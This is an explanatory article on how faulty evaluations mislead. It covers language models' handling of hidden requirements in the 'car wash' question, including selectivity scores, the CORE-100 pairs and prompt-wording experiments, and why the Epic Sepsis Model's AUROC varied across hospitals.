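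### Tests that hide failures

A faulty test can also make a model look better than it is. If test questions leak into the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a type of problem and has memorised a quarter of the questions on a test. It will score 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. On a fresh test it will score 60%. The drop looks like a failure to transfer, but it occurs only because the first score was too high.

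Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly because models may have seen existing test questions during training. The models they tested did worse on an American school mathematics competition from 2025 than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. Leaked questions from 2024 would explain this. The evidence is weak, because questions that are easier for people may not be easier for models, but it is a reason to prefer questions written after a model's training ended.

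Testing on data from a different source doesn't guarantee a fair result either. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Another version of the paper, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), lists the five shortcuts they looked for. A model might pick an answer because it shares words with the question, shares rare keywords with it, stands close to the question's words in the passage, has a typical length, or is the first name in the passage that is of the right type. Asked "Who designed the bridge?" about the sentence "Ann Lee opened the bridge that Tom Hale designed", a model using the last shortcut would answer "Ann Lee".

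The researchers measured how much accuracy each model lost on questions where a shortcut did not work. They then checked whether the models' scores on question sets from other sources revealed the same reliance on shortcuts. Some of these sets revealed it less well than an ordinary test on familiar data, partly because they contained the same shortcuts as the training data, like new photographs in which the cows still stand on grass.

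## Whether language models respond to the deciding fact or to the surface cue

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread quickly, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who saw the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

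Several of the views could explain how models answer this question. If models learn the wrong patterns, the mistake looks like a shortcut, because "a short distance means walk" is right for nearly every errand. Optimists about broader training would expect better models to stop making the mistake. Those who blame the tests might call the question a trick, and add that a model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account.

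The car wash question is a clean test because it needs no specialist knowledge and a single fact decides the answer. The question gives the distance, which suggests walking. It doesn't say that the car has to be there, but anyone who knows what a car wash is can work that out, unlike the roadworks that the parcel firm never recorded. A tester can also change a few words so that the customer only wants to buy a gift card there, which removes the need for the car, and see whether the answer changes.

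### How models and people answered

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 said drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 5 said drive every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave different answers on different runs. A survey company gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% said drive, about as often as GPT-5 (7 times out of 10). So some people also get the question wrong, at least when they answer quickly.

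One right answer proves little, because a model can reach it for an irrelevant reason. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on its first try, but its reason was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the point that driving would make sense if the car had to go into the car wash, but its answer was still to walk.

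### Selectivity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, object to counting right answers on questions like this one, because a model can answer "drive" either by taking account of where the car has to be or by habitually choosing the safer option. In the gift-card version, only the first kind of model switches to "walk".

They therefore ask each question in two versions, one with the hidden requirement and one without it. Call the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving, the heavy action. Selectivity is

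$$S = P(\text{heavy action} \mid \text{requirement holds}) - P(\text{heavy action} \mid \text{requirement removed})$$

A model whose answer always follows the requirement scores 1. A model that ignores it scores 0, whether it always drives or always walks.

GPT-5.4 chose the heavy action 91.6% of the time when the requirement held and 30.6% of the time when it didn't, so S = 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. Its average accuracy over the two versions is (91.6% + 69.4%)/2 = 80.5%, about 11 points below the 91.6% that an ordinary test would show. The difference is always half the gap between the rate of applying the requirement when it is absent and the rate of missing it when it holds, here (30.6 − 8.4)/2. An ordinary test therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that over-applies requirements more often than it misses them.

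### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues looked more closely at seven models with downloadable weights, which let researchers read the exact probability of each possible next word. They asked about car washes at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked the same about a coffee shop, which is reasonable to walk to if it is near. For each distance, they subtracted the log probability of "drive" from that of "walk", so a positive score means "walk" was more probable.

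If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change with d. If the requirement were only one influence among others, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount δ:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0$$

The second pattern fits all seven models. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97.

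| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Starts to prefer driving for coffee | Starts to prefer driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
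| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's score of +4.9 means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking to a car wash 10 metres away. The need to bring the car did matter, since the odds in favour of walking for coffee were more than 4,000 to 1, but the effect was far too small to change the answer. The distance itself pushed the model towards driving, the right choice, only beyond about a kilometre.

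GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make it prefer driving, and its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right because its score starts lower, not because it handles the requirement that the car be there differently. Other tests support this conclusion. In Wunderlich's test the same model said "drive" in one of ten tries, and on a wider set of questions where an object has to be at the destination, it was right only 31.7% of the time.

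The shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. A more important limitation is that the researchers read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" without letting the model write anything first. A model that works through the problem before answering might behave differently. The same additive pattern can also give right answers. When the researchers varied the distance over which someone had to carry a large purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, because the requirement's effect was large enough.

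### A wider set of questions

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and tested 14 models on them to find out how common the failure is. On the 142 prompts with a hidden requirement, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The average varied widely with the kind of requirement.

| Hidden requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
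| The method must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place must offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| A step or time window must be met | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |

Questions about the presence of an object were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy also fell as the surface cue got stronger. On 19 scenarios, each written in three versions, accuracy was 84.3% when the cue was weak (a car wash about two miles away), 76.1% when it was medium and 70.0% when it was strong (a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door).

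The 500 prompts include rewritten versions without the requirement, on which average accuracy was only 73.9%. These versions aren't a proper test of selectivity because they changed much more than the requirement. Of 100 pairs checked, only 4 came close enough to differing in a single fact.

### A hundred validated pairs

The researchers therefore built a second test, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ by one small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Five raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four raters agreed on the answer and the edit reversed that answer. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed. The final test contains 100 of the 141 candidates. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models each question seven times, with two labelled options.

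| Model | Heavy action, requirement holds | Heavy action, requirement removed | Selectivity | Right when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
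| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would come first on an ordinary test, but it comes fourth on selectivity because it applied requirements that weren't there in 18% of its answers. All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them. They over-applied every kind at a similar rate, from 19% to 28%, but the kind they mostly missed was the need for an object to be present. For example, when the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said drive only 46% of the time.

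DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model that scored higher than the human raters, at 0.876 to 0.867, but the margin of error on its score runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so this is a tie. Li and colleagues point out that the human score is also optimistic, because the test left out scenarios on which those same raters disagreed. People who had no part in choosing the scenarios would probably score lower, and more of the models might then match them.

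Raters also found the versions without the requirement a little less natural than the originals, scoring them about 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, against about 4. Some of the over-application may therefore come from models treating an odd request as the ordinary one it resembles. The models would still be failing to respond to the words that decide the answer, but this might happen less often in real conversations.

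Models do use the requirement when someone states it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points and Qwen3-32B 11. The other models gained at most 7 points, but most of them had little room to improve.

### Impossible tasks full of numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the general tendency salience bias, meaning that prominent details lead a model to calculate and overlook what the task needs. They wrote 1,145 requests that are full of numbers but impossible to fulfil. One asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how much change a shopper gets after paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. A model passes only if it says that the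 request is impossible and does not work out the plan.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and 8 of the 12 passed less than 30% of the time. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked first for selectivity, passed only 14.4% of the time. In another 33.2% of cases, it pointed out the problem early in its answer but worked out the plan anyway.

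These rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until they fooled a strong model and used only versions that did. The image test made only of photographs that one network got wrong was similarly selective. The requests are also open-ended, whereas the questions in CORE-100 offer two options, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

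Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. For cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, they asked the models about the impossible step on its own. The models correctly answered that it was impossible more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had already named the problem in their first answers to those cases. The experiment doesn't show what they knew in the cases where they never mentioned it.

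### A prompt that worked alone and failed in an application

A developer who meets this failure will probably try changing the instructions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several versions of the instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the car-wash question 20 times with each. The car wash was 100 metres away.

| Instructions | Answers of "drive" |
|---|---|
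| None | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 30% |
| Role, plus a four-step method: situation, task, action, result | 85% |
| Role, method and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

The method helped more than the facts did, probably because it made the model write down the goal before answering. The "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of the method's successes, and about the person in its three failures.

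Jo had noticed the car-wash problem while building an interview-coaching application whose instructions contained the same four steps, and took the results as support for that design. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), corrected that conclusion. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries when given short instructions with the four-step method. When given the application's own instructions, which included the same method but ran to more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

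Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion first. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the conclusion can't affect that conclusion.

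This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the long instructions also set an interview persona, word limits and rules about numbers, and Jo did not test them with only the conclusion-first lines removed. Jo also credits the new model with using the method better, but never ran that model without the method, so it might have answered correctly anyway. The experiment gives firmer evidence that a fix can work when tested on its own but fail in the application that needs it.

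### Why the fixes looked better than they were

Jo's question has only one right answer, "drive", so any instruction that made the model choose driving more often would look like an improvement. Wu and colleagues' tests of instructions have the same weakness. Telling the models to check first whether a task was possible raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every task in the set was impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to treat any request as impossible would have scored just as well.

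Li and colleagues tested instructions on both halves of their pairs, using four models. Three of the instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and these three instructions, only one clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's accuracy almost unchanged when the requirement held, so an ordinary test would not have shown any harm, but it raised over-application from 12% to 43% and cut selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

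An overall score can mislead even when a test includes prompts with and without a hidden requirement. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts without a hidden requirement. On prompts with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

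GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. The same instruction raised its score on the 500 prompts by 9 points, with gains on both kinds of prompt, so a habit of caution can't explain the improvement. In CORE-100 the instruction didn't help. All of GPT-5.4's missed requirements were cases where an object had to be present, and listing the conditions corrected almost none of them. The answer format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 asks for the choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand chooses before listing any conditions, which is the order that Jo blames. Li and colleagues say that the two tests differ in too many ways to identify one cause.

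The language models that researchers often use to mark answers can also go wrong when they are told what a question is testing. Li and colleagues removed the hidden requirement from a set of questions but still gave it to the grader, which then marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the grader saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

### The newest models

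Newer models miss the requirement less often. Of the ten models tested in CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time an object had to be present, and two others were right 96% of the time. This supports the view that many of these failures disappear as general models improve. Models have improved less on over-application, and the rate was still between 12% and 19% for the five best models.

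CORE-100 left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, and Li and colleagues ran it in July, so it can't cover models released since then. Some of the newer models have answered the car-wash question in informal polls on Opper's website, where several models answer the same question. In one poll, *I want to wash my car*, all seven models said to drive, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A second poll split evenly, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 recommending walking. In a third, GPT-5.5 said to drive, but Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3 said to walk. In a fourth, worded slightly differently, Claude Fable 5 said to drive and called the question "a classic trick question".

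These polls recorded one answer per model and included no version in which walking is right, so they can't show how reliable a model is. They do show that some recent models could still give either answer. Claude Fable 5's remark also points to a new problem. The question has been famous since February 2026, so later models may have been trained on text containing it and its answer. As with leaked test items, they may then answer correctly from memory.

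### What would show that the failure is gone

Several kinds of model would now get the famous question right, so telling them apart takes different questions. The new questions in this table stand for unpublished ones with a different object and errand. For example, a dog needs a vaccination at a vet's two doors away. In the version that doesn't require the dog to be there, the owner only needs to collect some tablets.

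| What drives the model's answers | Famous question | New question, object must be present | Same question, requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surface cue | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A memory of the famous question | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A habit of caution | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The requirement | Right | Right | Right |

The evidence would have to include many such pairs, written after the model's training ended. CORE-100 has only 16 scenarios in which an object must be present. If a model gets all n independent scenarios right, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 17% for 16 scenarios and about 1% for 300. On the versions without the requirement, the model should be compared with people who had no part in selecting the questions.

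A model that responds to the need for the car should also be as likely to recommend driving at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, while still recommending a walk to a nearby coffee shop. Finally, the result should hold when the question appears within the long instructions of a real application, including instructions that ask for the conclusion first. The model that answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with Jo's short instructions would have failed that last test.

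## Why a sepsis model scored differently from hospital to hospital

The car-wash tests changed one fact and kept the rest of the question the same. When a prediction model scores worse at a hospital than its developer reported, the hospital can't isolate the cause this way, because its patients, its doctors' habits and often its definition of the disease all differ from the developer's. Researchers have tried to separate these causes for the Epic Sepsis Model, using the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

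Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, fit many other illnesses. Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018. The company's records software covers 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 1 of the model is a logistic regression that uses data from the patient's electronic record, including any antibiotics recorded there. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a score reaches it, so that they can consider tests or treatment. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

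### A score far below the developer's

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three health systems. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, gives the main figures. The data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

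Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. That is 7% of the sepsis cases, or about one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

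In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis and its starting time differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened.

Five years later, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three independent studies of version 1 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. They calculated that 99.7% of the variation between sites was beyond what chance would produce. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance differences are tiny, so even modest real differences would give a figure near 100%. The range of scores is more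 informative. Sites scored from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

The pooled figure is based on fewer hospitals than it seems to be. Two of the 11 entries come from the same Michigan hospital and cover overlapping periods, so they probably count many patients twice. The other nine come from one hospital network.

### Sicker patients are harder to rank

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and having several illnesses at once were more common. Patel and colleagues got each hospital's results from the study's researchers.

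| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC of version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80, so a linear fit accounts for about 64% of the variation in AUROC. But the pattern depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the correlation is only about −0.2.

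Hospitals with a high sepsis rate usually also have sicker patients without sepsis, which can lower a model's AUROC even though the sepsis rate itself does not. Suppose the model ranks a patient with sepsis above a fairly healthy patient 90% of the time, but above a feverish cancer patient without sepsis only 60% of the time. If 80% of a hospital's patients without sepsis are fairly healthy and the rest are like the cancer patient, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. If only 30% are fairly healthy, it is 0.69. The model ranks each kind of pair equally well in both hospitals, but the second hospital has more of the hard pairs.

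The same model's score can vary widely even within one health system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model, released in 2022, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Scored on whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The choice of patients made as large a difference. Counting each patient once, the AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the patients had gone home from the emergency department without being admitted, and most of them were easy to rank below someone with sepsis.

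The cues also become weaker in sicker groups. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared the services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so this gap may overstate how much the cues weaken. Still, in some services, some standard signs of infection did not distinguish patients with sepsis from others.

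### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to patient records. Dutta and colleagues applied three common sets of rules to the same 198,494 encounters, keeping the model scores the same.

| Definition | What it requires | Encounters that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
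| Sepsis-3, common in research | Suspected infection and organ dysfunction | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Here, using a different definition of sepsis changed the AUROC by 0.09 for the same model and patients. Version 2 was trained to predict Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best under SEP-1.

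This makes it plausible that Epic's billing-code labels raised its original figures. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test in which version 1, scored against diagnosis-code labels, reached 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But that test took place at another hospital, so the labels may not be the reason. We also can't correct Epic's figures by subtracting 0.09. The 2021 Michigan study used a definition based on SEP-1, which gave the highest score at Mass General Brigham, and still found 0.63.

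### One score per patient or one per prediction

The model makes a new prediction every few minutes, so researchers have to choose whether to evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Most studies use each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this with evaluating every prediction separately. They tested version 2 of the model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The per-patient method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one, while the per-prediction method gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

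The per-patient method favours the model. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so earlier false alarms didn't count. For everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was only 4.7 hours, so the model usually had little time to raise a false alarm. Doctors on the ward see every alert, including those this method leaves out.

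The choice can also create differences between hospitals. Among the health systems that later tested version 2, the median patient received 93 scores at one and 11 at another. Suppose each score for a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of being falsely high, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 61% with 93 scores and 10% with 11. The real gap is smaller because scores taken minutes apart tend to be similar, but a hospital with long stays will still look worse on this measure even if each prediction is just as good.

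The gap between the two methods was much smaller at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC was 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction. Part of the reason may be that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results, so the model got no credit for reflecting that sepsis usually appears early.

The unit of evaluation does not explain the model's low AUROCs at Michigan. The second study there used each patient's highest score, the more generous method, and still found an AUROC of 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

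### When the inputs contain the doctors' suspicions

The second study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether version 1 identifies patients before doctors do. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, and some of these orders feed into the model. A high score may then reflect what the doctor already thinks, in which case the model is using the order as a shortcut.

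The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues recalculated the AUROC using only the scores from before a given moment.

| Scores counted | AUROC of version 1 |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
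| Before doctors ordered fluids | 0.61 |
| Before they ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before they placed any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 |

Before clinicians had placed any order, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it flagged one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged never developed it.

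The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 may also be partly because prediction is harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The harder task may therefore explain roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model, leaving about 0.06 for its reliance on doctors' orders. This split is approximate because nurses' scores can also reflect a suspicion of sepsis.

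### How much of the drop remains unexplained

The pooled AUROC is 0.11 to 0.18 lower than the values in Epic's range. At Michigan, changing only which scores counted moved the AUROC from 0.87, above Epic's range, to 0.62, far below it. Differences in timing could therefore account for the whole gap. The definition of sepsis and the mix of patients might together account for it too. The exact share of each is unknown because the effects overlap and cannot be added up, and because none of these studies scored the same patients by Epic's original method.

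The differences among the nine networked hospitals are easier to interpret, because one team tested them all. Epic's choice of labels can't explain why the same model scored 0.72 at one hospital and 0.54 at another. The sepsis rate accounts for at most about two-thirds of this variation, and the rest is unexplained. Hospital H, for example, scored 0.60 with a sepsis rate of 6.5%, while D scored 0.69 with a rate of 7.7%. Doctors' ordering habits may differ, which would matter for a model that relies on orders, but the published results don't include a test of this.

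Much of the drop in score was therefore probably an apparent failure. But the tests that gave version 1 its highest scores included predictions that came too late to be useful, and in the strictest test, it gave Michigan's doctors no early warning.

### A second version, trained locally

Version 2 replaces the weighted formula with an ensemble of decision trees, is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes, and can be retrained by each hospital on its own patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic responded to the meta-analysis by pointing out that it mostly covered first-generation models. The objection is fair, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

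Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), in which Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the locally trained version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the alerts caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
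| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors suspected it | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, so even it reached the top of Epic's original range at one site. Version 2 also relied less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers discarded scores made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

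Dutta and colleagues found a similar result at Mass General Brigham, with one exception. For Sepsis-3, discarding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but discarding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model's alerts became more precise at the same time, which suggests that the comparison had shifted towards patients ill enough to need a lactate test, who are harder to tell apart.

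Two features of the four-system study may make the model look better than it is. The study left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because version 2 is unreliable for them. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The alerts were also live, and Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But the hospitals were already using version 1's alerts before the switch.

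Local training may not be the main reason for the improvement. All four systems had retrained the model, so the study has no results for it without local training, but the copy near Boston that wasn't retrained locally reached 0.86 per patient, within the same range. Better labels and a more flexible model may account for much of the improvement. Hospitals would still need local data to choose a threshold, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

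### Why most alerts are false when the AUROC is high

At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 but four out of five flagged patients never developed sepsis. The share of flagged patients who do have the disease is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model flags; on specificity, the share of other patients it leaves alone; and on p, the share of all patients with sepsis:

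$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

At MetroHealth, the model's sensitivity was 60% and its specificity was 96%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 patients and varies only the sepsis rate. The rate in the first row is close to MetroHealth's actual rate.

| Patients with sepsis | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
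|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 108 | 393 | 22% |
| 640 | 384 | 374 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 79% |

In the first row, there are about 55 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. The model flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and only 4% of those without it, but the second group is so much larger that most of the flagged patients don't have sepsis. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

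Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity and specificity best, the model detected 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of all encounters.

Many hospitals limit the number of alerts by muting new ones for some hours after each alert. In the four-system study, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of them false. Near Boston, it lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, which mutes the later, correct alert.

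### Why Duke's Sepsis Watch kept its score

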